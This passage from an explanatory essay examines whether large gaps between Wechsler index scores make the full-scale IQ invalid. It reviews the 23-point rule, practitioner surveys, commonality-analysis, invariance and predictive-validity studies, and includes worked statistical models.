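Flanagan and Alfonso (2017) dropped the 23-point rule in *Essentials of WISC-V Assessment*, the successor to the 2004 handbook that is the rule's best-known source. They instead use base rates to decide whether a gap is unusual. When the gap is large, they no longer consider the FSIQ invalid, but they think it lacks the detail to describe the child's abilities fully.

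Susan Raiford, who directed the research for the WISC-V, explains the change in the book's foreword. She writes that gaps of 23 points had turned out to be quite common, both in norm groups and among children in clinics, and that overall scores had predicted school achievement equally well whether or not the parts were that far apart. For the first point she cites, among other sources, her 2016 book with Kaufman and Diane Coalson. Its chapter "Does WISC-V Scatter Matter?", which Troy Courville wrote with the three of them, covers scatter among indexes, among subtests and among the items within a subtest. So Kaufman helped write both the rule and some of the research that led his former co-author to abandon it.

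Mandolesi and colleagues, who set thresholds for rare gaps in both the FSIQ and the GAI, go further than Flanagan and Alfonso. They reject the word "uninterpretable" altogether because it would lead clinicians to ignore the FSIQ's predictive value, which they believe is unaffected by how much the scores vary.

The boy's FSIQ would fare differently under the successive rules:

| Rule | Scores compared | Gap that matters | Advice when the gap is that large | The boy's result |
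|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prifitera, Weiss and Saklofske, 1998 | Verbal and nonverbal | One found in under about 10% of people | Do not interpret the FSIQ | Passes, with 106 against about 103 |
| Fiorello and colleagues, 2002 | Every pair of indexes | Any statistically significant difference | Give the indexes more weight than the FSIQ | Fails, with six significant pairs out of ten |
| Flanagan and Kaufman, 2004 | Highest and lowest index | 23 points | Treat the FSIQ as invalid | Fails, with 29 points |
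| Flanagan and Alfonso, 2017 | Highest and lowest index | One that is unusual by its base rate | Interpret the FSIQ, but add detail | Not unusual, since about 30% of children have a gap as large |

Other guidance has changed less. Slaughter reports that the WAIS-IV and WISC-V manuals direct clinicians to start with the FSIQ, check the indexes for significant differences, and turn to the profile if they find meaningful variability. McGill objects that the manuals offer no evidence that this advice is valid, although the testing profession's standards call for such evidence. Slaughter also lists the 2018 edition of Sattler's textbook among the works that treat large scatter as a reason to set the FSIQ aside.

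Groth-Marnat and Wright take a more gradual view in their *Handbook of Psychological Assessment* (2016). In the passage that Slaughter quotes, they write that interpretations of the global measures "become less meaningful" as the differences grow, and they set no cutoff for validity. This avoids giving opposite verdicts to two children who differ by a single point, but it leaves clinicians to decide how much less meaningful a score is.

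In the DSM-5 chapter *Intellectual Disability (Intellectual Developmental Disorder)*, the American Psychiatric Association (2013) warns that "highly discrepant individual subtest scores may make an overall IQ score invalid". It adds that profiles from neuropsychological testing are more useful than a single IQ for understanding someone's intellectual abilities, partly because they help with planning for school and work.

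The warning is weaker than the 23-point rule, which people often cite it to support, and it concerns subtests rather than indexes. The association writes "may" and gives no threshold. The boy's subtest scores vary less than most children's, so the warning would hardly apply to him even though he fails the 23-point rule. The same chapter still describes people with intellectual disability as scoring about 65 to 75 or lower, which assumes that the clinician has an overall score.

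The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities puts more trust in the full-scale IQ, and schools and benefit agencies also use its definition of intellectual disability. According to a court brief by The Arc (2024), a disability organisation, the association's 2021 manual treats individually administered tests that yield a full-scale IQ as best practice for diagnosis. The brief also cites a strong consensus among clinicians that short tests and partial scores cannot replace a full assessment when the matter is important. It mainly criticises evaluators who give or score only part of a test to save time, but much the same objection would apply to a clinician who gave the whole test and then based the diagnosis on one index.

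### What psychologists do

Surveys suggest that many practitioners follow some version of the rule. In 2000 Pfeiffer and colleagues surveyed 354 school psychologists and found that 89 percent used index scores, subtest profiles or both when interpreting the children's test. That figure doesn't show how many psychologists rejected the FSIQ, since a person can interpret the parts and the total together.

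In a 2020 survey by Kranzler and colleagues, 62 percent of 1,317 practising school psychologists said they do not interpret the FSIQ when the index scores differ significantly. About four in five children in the sample Fiorello and colleagues used had at least one statistically significant difference between index scores, so if the psychologists mean "significantly" in the statistical sense, they must set aside most of the FSIQs they calculate. More likely, many of them have a larger gap in mind or apply the rule less often than they say. Benson and colleagues found in 2019 that just over half of psychologists routinely used some form of profile analysis.

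The rule survives partly because students keep learning it. Farmer and colleagues found in 2021 that guidebooks and technical manuals still encouraged clinicians to disregard the FSIQ when scatter is large. Grieve was teaching the 23-point version in 2020, three years after Flanagan and Alfonso had given it up. According to *Construct Validity of IQ in the Presence of Scatter* (April 2026), practitioners often learn that scatter can make an FSIQ "noncohesive", despite a lack of empirical support for the idea.

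## Whether large gaps change what the full-scale IQ measures

The main evidence that scatter changes the meaning of an FSIQ comes from a 2002 study by Fiorello and colleagues. They used norm data for the WISC-III, an older edition with four indexes: verbal comprehension, perceptual organisation, freedom from distractibility (roughly, working memory) and processing speed. They excluded children with an FSIQ below 80 or above 120 to keep intellectual disability and giftedness out of the sample. Of the remaining 873 children, 707 had variable profiles, meaning at least one significant difference between indexes, and 166 had flat ones.

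Children with variable profiles and children with flat ones had nearly the same average FSIQ (100.24 and 100.21). But the variance shared by all four indexes, which the researchers labelled *g*, explained 64 percent of the variance in FSIQ among children with flat profiles and only 2 percent among those with variable profiles. They interpret the FSIQ as a measure of general ability in about a fifth of children and as "simply an ability summary" in the rest.

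They found the same pattern in two small clinical groups. All four indexes shared 3 percent of the variance in FSIQ among 47 children with learning disabilities and 2 percent among 51 with ADHD. A follow-up, *Interpreting Intelligence Test Results for Children with Disabilities* (Fiorello, Hale and colleagues, 2007), analysed 128 children with learning disabilities, 71 with ADHD and 29 with traumatic brain injuries. The indexes again shared little of the variance in FSIQ, and the researchers concluded that clinicians should interpret these children's abilities separately.

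If that reading is right, the rule against interpreting the FSIQ has a sound basis. But scatter often disappears by the time a child takes the test again, so the FSIQ would, oddly, have to measure general ability in the same child on one occasion and not on another.

### How commonality analysis divides up a score

Both studies used commonality analysis, which the online explainer *Making sense of commonality analysis* describes as a way to split the variance a regression explains into parts unique to each predictor and parts that predictors share. Fiorello and colleagues had a good reason to choose it, because the FSIQ and the indexes contain mostly the same subtests, and an ordinary stepwise regression attributes the variance they share to whichever score the researcher enters first.

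The method is easiest to follow with two indexes that correlate at 0.5 and an FSIQ that is simply their sum.

1. Predict the FSIQ from both indexes together. Since the FSIQ is their sum, they explain 100 percent of its variance.
2. Predict the FSIQ from one index alone. It explains (1 + r)/2 of the variance, where r is the correlation between the indexes. With r at 0.5, that is 75 percent.
3. Subtract. The other index must add the missing 25 percent, which is its unique part. The two indexes are interchangeable here, so each has a unique part of 25 percent.
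4. The remaining 50 percent is the shared part, which either index could have predicted without the other.

In general:

shared part = r

each unique part = (1 − r)/2

Four indexes give fifteen parts: one unique to each index, and one shared by each pair, each trio and all four. The 64 and 2 percent figures are for the part shared by all four.

With two indexes, the results depend only on r, the correlation between them. The analysis uses no outside measure of general ability, such as another test or a school record. If the results differ between two groups of children, the indexes correlate more strongly in one group than in the other.

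### Sorting children by flatness changes the correlation

Sorting children by the gap between their scores is bound to produce such a difference. If someone sorted pairs of sisters into those of nearly equal height and the rest, the sisters' heights would correlate almost perfectly in the first group and much less in the second, even though the tape measure was equally accurate for everyone.

For two indexes with the same standard deviation, the correlation within any group is:

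correlation = (variance of the sums − variance of the gaps) / (variance of the sums + variance of the gaps)

If a child's two scores follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, their sum is independent of the gap between them. Sorting children by gap therefore changes the variance of the gaps but not of the sums. With a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of 0.5, the sums have a variance of 675 and the gaps a variance of 225. The variance of the gaps is about 42 among children whose gap is under 11.75 points, the critical difference in one of Pearson's sample reports, and about 464 among the rest.

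| Children included | Correlation between the two indexes | Shared part | Each unique part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 50% | 25% |
| Gap under 11.75 points | 0.88 | 88% | 6% |
| Gap of 11.75 points or more | 0.19 | 19% | 41% |
| Gap of 23 points or more | −0.14 | −14% | 57% |

All four rows describe the same test and the same population. Commonality analysis can produce negative shares like the one in the last row. Among children chosen because their two scores are far apart, a high score on one index tends to go with a low score on the other.

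We can apply the same reasoning to four indexes and compare the result with published findings. In a hypothetical population, every pair of indexes correlates at 0.5, *g* is the only reason they correlate, and the FSIQ is the sum of the four. Under these assumptions, the FSIQ correlates at 0.89 with *g* both among children with flat profiles and among children with variable ones.

We can treat these imaginary children as Fiorello and colleagues treated the real ones. We exclude children with an FSIQ outside 80 to 120 and call a profile variable if its highest and lowest indexes are at least 13.4 points apart. This puts 81 percent of children in the variable group, as in the real sample.

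| Share of FSIQ variance | All profiles | Flat profiles | Variable profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all four indexes, calculated for every FSIQ | 25% | 76% | 19% |
| Shared by all four indexes, calculated for FSIQs of 80 to 120 | 5% | 57% | 3% |
| Shared by all four indexes, found by Fiorello and colleagues | – | 64% | 2% |
| Four unique parts together, calculated for FSIQs of 80 to 120 | 50% | 10% | 58% |
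| Four unique parts together, found by Fiorello and colleagues | – | 9% | 61% |

The calculated figures are close to the published ones, even though the calculation simplifies the WISC-III, in which the verbal and perceptual indexes counted for much more of the FSIQ than the other two. The published results are therefore nearly what we would expect if the FSIQ worked equally well for everyone.

The restriction to FSIQs between 80 and 120 turns out to matter a great deal. It narrows the range of the totals but not of the gaps, so it lowers the correlations among the indexes, from 0.50 to about 0.25 in the imaginary population. The part shared by all four indexes is very sensitive to this:

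part shared by all four = 6r³ / ((1 + r)(1 + 2r))

Because of the cube, halving the correlation from 0.50 to 0.25 cuts the shared part from 25 percent to 5 percent, even before anyone sorts the children by how flat their score profiles are.

Labeling the variance shared by all four indexes *g* is also a mistake. In the imaginary population, before any restriction or sorting, *g* accounts for 80 percent of the variance in the FSIQ, but the part shared by all four indexes is only 25 percent. Each index measures *g* imperfectly, so when only one index predicts some of the FSIQ variance, commonality analysis counts that variance as unique to that index, even though some of it is *g* that the other three did not capture.

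A narrow range of FSIQs may also help explain the results for the clinical groups, which were not sorted by flatness. If their range was similarly narrow, the calculation for all profiles gives an expected shared part of about 5 percent and unique parts totaling about 50 percent. The actual figures were 2 and 47 percent for the children with ADHD, and 3 and 58 percent for the children with learning disabilities. A narrow range is plausible, since clinicians do not usually diagnose a learning disability in a child with very low overall ability. The groups were also small, and 29 children with brain injuries are very few for estimating fifteen separate parts.

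This doesn't prove that the FSIQ measures *g* in children with variable profiles, because the calculation assumes that it does. But commonality analysis would give much the same result even if the FSIQ worked well for these children, so the two studies are very weak evidence for the rule.

### The published dispute

Slaughter lists comments by Dana and Dawes (2007), Daniel (2007) and Schneider (2008) that criticised the 2007 study's method and conclusions. According to Slaughter, these researchers' own investigations found that the FSIQ remained a valid estimate of overall ability in people with significant scatter. Another paper in the same journal issue, *Validity of the full-scale IQ when there is significant variability* (2007), found that the FSIQ predicted school achievement well regardless of scatter.

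The original researchers replied to their critics in Hale, Fiorello and colleagues (2007), *Is the Demise of IQ Interpretation Justified?* They gave statistical and clinical arguments for interpreting the scores of children with disabilities or variable profiles one child at a time. They also tried to shift the discussion from the "academic rhetoric of global intelligence" to what makes testing useful for individual children. The reply appeared in the same issue as Dana and Dawes's comment, but it could not have addressed Daniel's comment, published three issues later, or Schneider's, published the following year.

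Their clinical argument is stronger than their statistical one, but it supports reporting the indexes rather than rejecting the FSIQ. Their claim that the FSIQ measures something else in most children rested on the statistical argument.

### Estimating *g* from an uneven profile

A direct approach is to ask whether a set of scores gives less information about *g* when the scores are far apart. The simplest model that can answer this has one general factor. Each index score combines *g* with a part specific to that index, and all are normally distributed. The loading is the correlation between an index and *g*. If the squared loading is 0.5, *g* accounts for half the variance in each index, and any two indexes correlate at 0.5.

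One child might score 110 on all five indexes, while another scores 140, 125, 110, 95 and 80. Both sets of scores add up to 550. A few steps give the most probable value of *g* for each child, with all scores expressed in standard deviations from the mean.

1. Before the test, the best guess for *g* is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. For a child with a given *g*, each score should fall around 0.707 × *g*, with a variance of 0.5.
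2. The most probable *g* is the one that makes the following total as small as possible: *g*² plus, for each score, (score − 0.707 × *g*)² / 0.5.
3. Multiplying out the squares turns the total into 6*g*² − 2.83 × *g* × (sum of the scores) + 2 × (sum of the squared scores).
4. The last term does not contain *g*. It is the same for every value of *g* one might try, so it cannot favour one value over another.
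5. The total is smallest when *g* = 0.236 × (sum of the scores), and the standard error of this estimate is √(1/6), or 0.41.

The two children have the same sum, 3.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimate for both is 0.79, or about 112 on the IQ scale, with a standard error of about 6 points. The spread of the scores enters the calculation only through the sum of their squares, which drops out in the fourth step. An uneven profile therefore doesn't change the estimate of *g* or make it less certain.

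If the indexes have different loadings, the plain sum becomes a weighted sum, but the spread still drops out in the same way.

The standard error of 6 is twice the 3.00 that Pearson gives for the boy's FSIQ because it describes uncertainty about *g*, while Pearson's figure covers only measurement error. Even a total that never changed on retesting would include some of what is specific to the five abilities, so it would not equal *g*. Under this model, a clinician making a statement about *g* should allow for a range from about 100 to about 124 for both children, including the one with five scores of 110.

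The overall score of 112 is equally informative about both children's *g*, but it is a poor guide to the second child's particular strengths and weaknesses. If both children took a test of a sixth broad ability that shared only *g* with the other five, the model would predict a score of about 108 for each, with the same margin of error. If they instead took another test of the ability on which the second child scored 80, we would expect the second child to do much worse than the first.

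Schneider (2022), in *Statistical and Clinical Interpretation Guidelines for School Neuropsychological Assessment*, likewise concludes that composites in general are usually just as valid when their scores are discrepant as when they are similar. He explains that when two scores disagree, one is probably a moderate overestimate and the other a moderate underestimate, so the errors tend to cancel. Two similar scores may both be too high or both too low, and the profile would not show it.

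His explanation best fits two tests of the same ability. A 60-point gap between indexes cannot be measurement error, and the second child really is much better at some things than at others. But a specific talent acts like an error in estimating *g*, because it raises one index above what *g* alone would produce. The sum of the indexes can still estimate *g* because talents and weaknesses in different areas tend to offset one another.

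### When a profile casts doubt on the model

The argument so far assumes that the model fits the child being tested. An extremely uneven profile can be a reason to doubt that. *A note on residual M-distances for identifying aberrant response patterns* (Schuster and Lubbe, 2019) notes that, in general, a statistical model can fit a large proportion of people well and still fail to explain the unusual responses of a few.

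The Mahalanobis distance is a standard tool for finding such people. It measures how far a set of scores lies from the expected scores, allowing for the correlations among them. In *Detecting Unusual Score Patterns in the Context of Relevant Predictors* (2023), Schneider and Ji explain its use in psychological assessment and combine it with conditional distributions, which describe the scores to expect from a person given what is already known about them. Here, the combined method can be used to measure how unusual the second child's profile is among children with the same total.

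1. The scores differ from their average of 110 by 30, 15, 0, −15 and −30. The squares of these differences add up to 2,250.
2. The specific part of each index has a variance of half of 225, or 112.5. Dividing 2,250 by 112.5 gives 20, which is the squared distance.
3. Under the model, this number follows a chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of scores because the total is already known. The average value is 4. Only about one person in 2,000 would reach 20.

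| | Child with five scores of 110 | Child with 140, 125, 110, 95 and 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of *g* | 112 | 112 |
| Standard error | 6 | 6 |
| Squared distance | 0 | 20 |
| Children with a profile at least this uneven | All | About 1 in 2,000 |

Very flat profiles are also rare. Fewer than one child in 200 would have all five indexes within 5 points of each other, though clinicians seldom find such a profile suspicious.

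The boy in Pearson's sample report has a squared distance of about 4.6, and roughly a third of children would have a higher one, so his 29-point gap gives no reason to think that the model fails for him. Pearson's other sample child, with three indexes above 130 but only 94 for working memory and 100 for processing speed, has a squared distance of 13.2, which about one child in 100 would reach. But the model assumes that every index depends on *g* to the same degree, and a profile can look strange simply because the model is too crude. With the shares that de Jong's breakdown implies, in which processing speed depends on *g* much less than the other indexes do, the distance falls to 9.4, which about one child in 20 would reach.

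Even a rare profile does not show that the model is wrong for the child, since a country with millions of children will have thousands with one-in-2,000 profiles. How suspicious to be depends on how often the model fails to fit a child and how common such profiles are among the children it does not fit. Suppose, for illustration, that the model fits 99 children in 100, and that one in 20 of the rest have a profile as uneven as the second child's. Among 200,000 children, about 99 of the 198,000 who fit the model would have such a profile, and so would 100 of the 2,000 who do not. A child with that profile would therefore have about an even chance of being one the model does not fit.

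A gap of 23 points is much less informative, because more than half of the children who fit the model have one. Even if every child who did not fit the model also had one, finding such a gap would raise the chance that a child does not fit from 1 percent to less than 2 percent. Any threshold for suspicion should be far higher. About one child in 100 has a gap of 49 points or more between the highest and lowest index, again assuming correlations of 0.5.

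Schneider thinks the least controversial use of a rare gap is to prompt a check for scoring errors. If there is reason to doubt a score, he recommends further testing with measures of similar abilities. If the gap remains, the clinician can interpret it and can also combine all the legitimate scores into a composite. This seems better than discarding the full-scale IQ, because it addresses the score that might be wrong.

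The normal distribution is also an assumption, and it favors the FSIQ. It implies that a score shifts the estimate of *g* in proportion to its distance from the mean, however extreme the score is. If specific talents or testing mishaps produced extreme scores more often than a normal distribution allows, the best estimate would give less weight to a score far from the others. The spread would then affect both the estimate and its uncertainty. This would make little difference for ordinary gaps, but it could matter a lot for a child who scores 120 on four indexes and 60 on the fifth.

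### What would throw the estimate off

Unequal loadings can change the estimate of *g* considerably. With the shares from de Jong's breakdown, the best estimate gives fluid reasoning nearly four times the weight of processing speed. Suppose the second child scores 95 on verbal comprehension, 125 on visual spatial ability and 110 on working memory. If the 140 is for fluid reasoning and the 80 is for processing speed, the estimate of *g* is about 119. If those two scores are swapped, the estimate is about 105, even though the sum of the indexes is the same.

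The problem hardly exists for a child with a flat profile, because the weights make little difference when all the scores are alike. Scatter therefore matters here, but its effect depends on which scores are high and which are low. The remedy is to weight the scores properly, which the FSIQ already does in part. Schneider explains that it counts verbal comprehension and fluid reasoning double because they usually contribute more than the other abilities to predicting a wide range of outcomes.

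An invalid score can do as much damage. A child might mishear the instructions or have practised the task, or the examiner might read the wrong row of a table. If the 80 in the uneven profile is invalid, the other four scores, with equal loadings, give an estimate of about 120 instead of 112. If the 140 is invalid, the estimate falls to about 103. Scatter may help a clinician spot the problem, since an invalid score often stands out. But an invalid score can also make a profile look flat, for example if a noise in the corridor distracts a child who would have scored 140 and the child gets 110 instead.

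Subtest scores have a floor of 1 and a ceiling of 19, so a child who earns a 19 may have barely reached that score or may be far better than the test can show. The model uses the 19 as it stands, so it will tend to underestimate a child whose ability is above the ceiling. The ceiling also hides scatter, because two abilities above the top of the scale both score 19. The floor hides scatter in the same way for people with severe disabilities. In these cases a narrow gap between scores may be more misleading than a wide one.

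The estimate can also fail because the child comes from a population in which the test works differently. A child who has been learning English for a year may score low on verbal comprehension because of limited English rather than weak verbal reasoning, and the norm group's loadings would not apply to this child. AI systems are a more extreme case, since they do not belong to any human population. A wide gap might be the first sign of such a problem, but it does not identify the cause.

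### Testing whether the measurement changes

Psychologists test for measurement invariance to check whether a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in different populations. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age* explains that a test should show differences between people only if they differ in what it measures. If a test does not meet that condition, a group may need its own norms.

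Researchers usually test this in stages. They first check whether the same subtests group under the same abilities across groups (configural invariance), then whether the loadings are equal (metric invariance). At a stricter stage, they check whether children with equal ability get equal scores on average, regardless of group.

*Measurement Invariance of the WISC-V across a Clinical Sample of Children* (Becker, Maurer and colleagues, 2024) compared 91 children and adolescents with ADHD with 91 controls matched on sex, age, migration background, and either parental education or type of school. The ten main subtests grouped the same way and had equal loadings in both groups, but full invariance did not hold. Equal loadings suggest that the scores reflect the same abilities in children with ADHD. But without full invariance, a child with ADHD and a child without it could have the same ability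 and still tend to get different scores on some subtests. A clinician could therefore have good reason to be careful with the FSIQ of a child with ADHD even if the child's profile were flat.

Comparing people with and without scatter is harder, because researchers have to form the groups from the same scores they are studying. Factor analysis, which looks for the dimensions behind a set of correlations, has this problem. McGill applied it to people with scattered scores on the Kaufman Assessment Battery for Children, a rival test, and still found the battery's five expected factors. Slaughter reports that Ayoub (2020) replicated the finding.

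Slaughter then did a similar analysis of the WAIS-IV with 616 people who had significant scatter and 595 who did not. Among the people with scatter, the four expected factors appeared, and the general factor still accounted for more of the variance than any other factor.

These results count against the idea that general ability disappears from the scores of people with scatter. But the size of the general factor is no more trustworthy here than in commonality analysis, because sorting people by scatter itself changes the correlations. If four indexes correlate at 0.5 and a researcher splits people into a flatter half and a more scattered half, the average correlation becomes about 0.74 in the flatter half and about 0.35 in the scattered half. A weaker general factor in the scattered group would therefore not be evidence against the FSIQ. It is mildly reassuring, though not a demanding test,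 that the general factor was still the largest despite the sorting.

*Construct Validity of IQ in the Presence of Scatter*, published online in *Assessment* on 17 April 2026, applies the invariance approach to scatter. This approach is better than commonality analysis because it can test whether each score still rises with *g* at the same rate.

In the imaginary population with four equally loaded indexes, a given increase in *g* raises every index by the same amount in children with flat profiles and children with variable ones, and children with the same *g* have the same average scores in both groups. The groups differ in the variance that *g* does not explain, which is about three times as large in the variable group because of how the groups were formed. An invariance study that found only this difference would have found no fault with the FSIQ.

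Differences in loadings or average scores would be more serious evidence, but they also need careful interpretation. On the real test, processing speed depends on *g* less than the other indexes do, so children with very high or very low *g* are more likely to end up in the scattered group. Sorting children by scatter can therefore distort the loadings by itself. A researcher can check for this by simulating children for whom the test works identically, sorting them by the same rule, and comparing whether the real groups differ more than the simulated ones.

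## Whether the full-scale IQ still predicts when the parts disagree

Factor analyses and invariance studies, including the one from 2026, compare the parts of an intelligence test with each other. Researchers can also check the rule against interpreting an uneven FSIQ by using measures outside the test. If large gaps make the FSIQ meaningless, it should predict how well people read, write and calculate less accurately when the gaps are large.

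Researchers usually check this by fitting an equation to people who have taken both an intelligence test and a school achievement test:

achievement = a + b × FSIQ + c × scatter + d × (FSIQ × scatter)

The last term is the interaction, and its coefficient, *d*, matters most for testing the rule. Suppose that among people with flat profiles, 10 extra points of FSIQ go with 7 extra points in reading. If the rule is right, 10 extra points should go with fewer than 7 among people with large gaps, and *d* should be negative. If *d* is zero, they should go with 7 for everyone. The coefficient *c* measures whether people with scatter do better or worse at school than other people with the same FSIQ.

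### Studies of children and adults

Watkins, Glutting and Lei published the best-known test of this question in 2007, using three samples of 412, 460 and 136 children. The 460 were in special education. Children in the other two samples had taken both a Wechsler intelligence test and a Wechsler achievement test so that the publisher could link the scores. Within each sample, the researchers compared equal numbers of children with and without a statistically significant gap between indexes, matched on FSIQ, age, gender and race or ethnicity. In the special education sample, they also matched on type of disability.

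Without the matching on FSIQ, the children with scatter might have had a narrower range of FSIQs, and that alone could have made the FSIQ seem to predict less well for them.

In all three samples the FSIQ predicted reading and mathematics. Neither scatter nor its interaction with FSIQ significantly improved the prediction.

In most of these studies, participants took both tests at about the same time, so "predict" only means "correlate with". In 2008, Freberg and colleagues tested whether students' first FSIQ predicted their later achievement. They used records of students aged 6 to 13 whom psychologists had evaluated twice for special education, about three years apart. They again matched students with and without significant gaps, and the FSIQ remained a valid predictor for those with gaps.

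A defender of the rule could call this test unfair because significant gaps are so common. Kotz, Watkins and McDermott partly answered that objection in 2008 by looking at rare gaps as well as significant ones. They used the Differential Ability Scales, a rival battery with its own overall score, and Slaughter reports that their results agreed with the 2007 study. Ryan, Kreiner and Burton's 2002 comparison of adults with high and low scatter also agreed with it.

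Two members of that team studied the question again twenty years later. Ryan, Kreiner and colleagues (2022), in *Does High Scatter on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale-Fourth Edition General Ability*, tested 330 people with neurological, psychiatric or neurodevelopmental disorders and 59 who were referred for testing but had no diagnosable disorder. They used the General Ability Index instead of the FSIQ as the predictor, and Wechsler Memory Scale scores instead of school achievement as the outcome. Scatter did not significantly change the relationship between the index and any of the memory scores.

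McGill used the norm group of the Kaufman battery. Of the 2,025 participants aged 7 to 18, 1,209 (60 percent) had a gap of at least 23 points between their highest and lowest indexes, close to the 54 percent that the simple model with five indexes predicts. Among these 1,209, the overall score strongly predicted achievement, and McGill described what the separate indexes added as trivial.

### The same slope but larger errors

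A regression line can have the same slope in two groups and still fit one of them less well. Suppose two children both have an FSIQ of 100, but one scores 120 for verbal comprehension and 80 for working memory, and the other scores the reverse. If reading depends more on verbal comprehension, the FSIQ will predict too low a reading score for the first child and too high a score for the second. Averaged over many such children, the errors cancel, and the slope stays the same.

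This cancellation is exact in the imaginary population from the earlier calculations, where all the scores follow a normal distribution, so the interaction would be zero even if reading depended heavily on a child's profile. Studies that report only a null interaction therefore show that the FSIQ's predictions are right on average for people with scatter, but not how far off they are for each person.

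Slaughter's dissertation covers 1,211 people who had taken a Woodcock-Johnson achievement test. Most were college students whom the clinic had evaluated for learning and attention problems between 2009 and 2020. Slaughter ran separate regressions for the 616 people with a gap of 23 points or more (the scattered group) and the other 595 (the flat group), but did not test the interaction.

The table gives Slaughter's percentages, along with slopes and errors calculated from the published standard deviations. Each cell lists the flat group first. The typical error is the standard deviation of the differences between predicted and actual scores.

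| Achievement score | Variance the FSIQ explains | Variance the four indexes add | Slope for FSIQ | Typical error, FSIQ alone | Typical error, FSIQ and indexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic fluency | 45% / 35% | 9% / 23% | 0.70 / 0.66 | 9.7 / 11.2 | 8.9 / 9.1 |
| Basic reading | 32% / 32% | 7% / 14% | 0.51 / 0.58 | 9.4 / 10.4 | 8.9 / 9.3 |
| Basic writing | 26% / 29% | 13% / 21% | 0.46 / 0.62 | 9.8 / 12.1 | 9.0 / 10.2 |
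| Math calculation | 47% / 37% | 5% / 16% | 0.79 / 0.73 | 10.7 / 11.9 | 10.2 / 10.3 |

The slopes in the scattered group are slightly lower for fluency and mathematics and higher for reading and writing, so they show no general loss. The figures for writing are the least certain, because fewer than half of each group took the writing tests. But the errors are 11 to 23 percent larger in the scattered group for all four scores.

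Adding the four indexes removes most of that difference. For mathematics, the typical error falls to 10.2 points in the flat group and 10.3 in the scattered group. The FSIQ was less accurate for people with scatter mainly because it left out their profile, so a clinician can recover most of the lost accuracy by reading the indexes alongside the FSIQ.

Some of the contrast follows from how Slaughter formed the groups. Each person in the flat group had indexes within 22 points of each other, so the profile could add little to the full-scale IQ. The factor analysis reflects the same selection. The general factor accounted for 91 percent of the variance the subtests shared in the flat group, but 47 percent in the scattered group. In the flat group, the usual criteria suggested one or two factors instead of the four the test is supposed to have.

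Slaughter reads the results differently and encourages psychologists to accept that "scatter does not matter", partly because the FSIQ explained more variance than the indexes added. But Slaughter entered the FSIQ first, so the variance it shared with the indexes was attributed to it. The four indexes almost completely determine the FSIQ, so in the scattered group they would have explained close to 53 percent of the variance in mathematics by themselves, compared with 37 percent for the FSIQ.

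Slaughter also points out that no single index added more than 2.4 percent, but that is what each index added after the FSIQ and the other three indexes were already in the equation. Anyone who knows the FSIQ and three of the indexes can work out the fourth almost exactly, so the fourth can add almost nothing. A working-memory score could be very informative about someone's arithmetic by itself and still look trivial in this analysis.

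In a 2013 dissertation on the Woodcock-Johnson III, McGill found that the overall score explained 39 to 60 percent of the variance in achievement among people with scatter, and that the separate scores explained another 3 to 33 percent. The separate scores added more as scatter increased, particularly for reading. McGill still advised against discarding the overall score. The evidence supports that advice better than it supports ignoring scatter.

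### A study that found a loss

Kim and colleagues are the main exception. They searched a developmental clinic's records from 2018 to 2022 and found 76 patients aged 6 to 16 who had taken both the WISC-V and the Woodcock-Johnson IV achievement tests. About half were autistic, 59 percent had ADHD, and some had both. Their FSIQs ranged from 55 to 132, and the gaps between their highest and lowest indexes ranged from 11 to 69 points.

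The interaction was significant for four of the six achievement scores, and in the direction the rule predicts. It was largest for academic skills:

slope for FSIQ = 1.132 − 0.021 × scatter

At a gap of 15 points, the slope would be about 0.8, so two children 10 points apart in FSIQ should be about 8 points apart in academic skills. At a gap of 45 points, the slope would be about 0.18, so a 10-point difference in FSIQ should correspond to a difference of less than 2 points in academic skills. The FSIQ would be nearly useless for predicting academic skills in children with gaps that large.

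The formula cannot be right over the whole range, because the slope reaches zero at a gap of about 54 points and then turns negative. At 69 points, the largest gap in the sample, it predicts that children with higher FSIQs will do worse at school. A straight line fitted to 76 children can depend heavily on a few unusual ones.

The two scores without a significant interaction were reading and mathematics, the same subjects that Watkins, Glutting and Lei tested. The four significant results overlap, because the broad achievement score contains many of the same subtests as the other three. A strict correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008, and only the academic skills result (0.005) meets it.

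Slaughter's figures can be used to check Kim and colleagues' result directly, because both studies used the Woodcock-Johnson academic fluency score. Kim and colleagues found that the slope fell by 0.019 for each point of scatter. Slaughter's two groups probably differed by about 16 points in their average gap, so the slope should have been about 0.3 lower in the scattered group. It was 0.03 lower, with a margin of error of about 0.1. This is strong evidence against a drop of about 0.3 among college students with learning and attention problems, though one that large could still occur in children with more severe disorders.

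A loss of predictive accuracy would also be most plausible when the gaps are very large. If the five indexes correlate at 0.5, fewer than one child in 20,000 should have a gap of 69 points. Such a child may have an invalid score, perhaps because of a motor problem or a refusal to continue with a subtest, which would make the FSIQ a poorer predictor. Kim and colleagues describe the FSIQ as a robust predictor when scatter is not large, for example below 30 points.

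### How much the null results can rule out

A study that finds no significant interaction may have been too small to detect one. Suppose the FSIQ correlates at 0.65 with achievement among children with flat profiles. With 206 children in each group, as in the first sample that Watkins, Glutting and Lei used, a study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the correlation among children with scatter fell to about 0.42. With 68 in each group, as in their third sample, that correlation would have to fall to about 0.23.

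In such a comparison, the effect that Kim and colleagues found for broad achievement would be smaller than that. In the simple model with four indexes, the average range is about 10 points for children without a significant gap and about 25 for children with one. Over that 15-point difference, the slope would fall by about a fifth. An analysis of either of the two larger samples in the 2007 study would probably have missed a fall of that size, while an analysis of all three samples together would have had about a 75% chance of detecting it.

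The null results therefore rule out a collapse in the FSIQ's predictive value at ordinary gaps, which "invalid" would seem to imply, but they are less informative about a modest decline. The evidence against that comes more from the agreement among several studies and from Slaughter's much larger groups.

Few of the people in these studies had extreme gaps. The 2007 study counted a child as having scatter if any difference was statistically significant. Based on the percentages Ryan and colleagues report, only 40 of 389 people had verbal and perceptual indexes more than 22 points apart. Slaughter required a gap of at least 23 points, but if the gaps were spread roughly as the simple model implies, only about 60 to 90 of the 616 people in the scattered group had a gap of 40 points or more.

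This evidence is good enough for judging the 23-point rule, which applies to many people with gaps in the twenties and thirties. It is much less useful to a clinician assessing a child whose indexes are 60 points apart. None of these studies had a large sample of such children, who would be hard to find outside a network of specialist clinics.

### What school achievement leaves out

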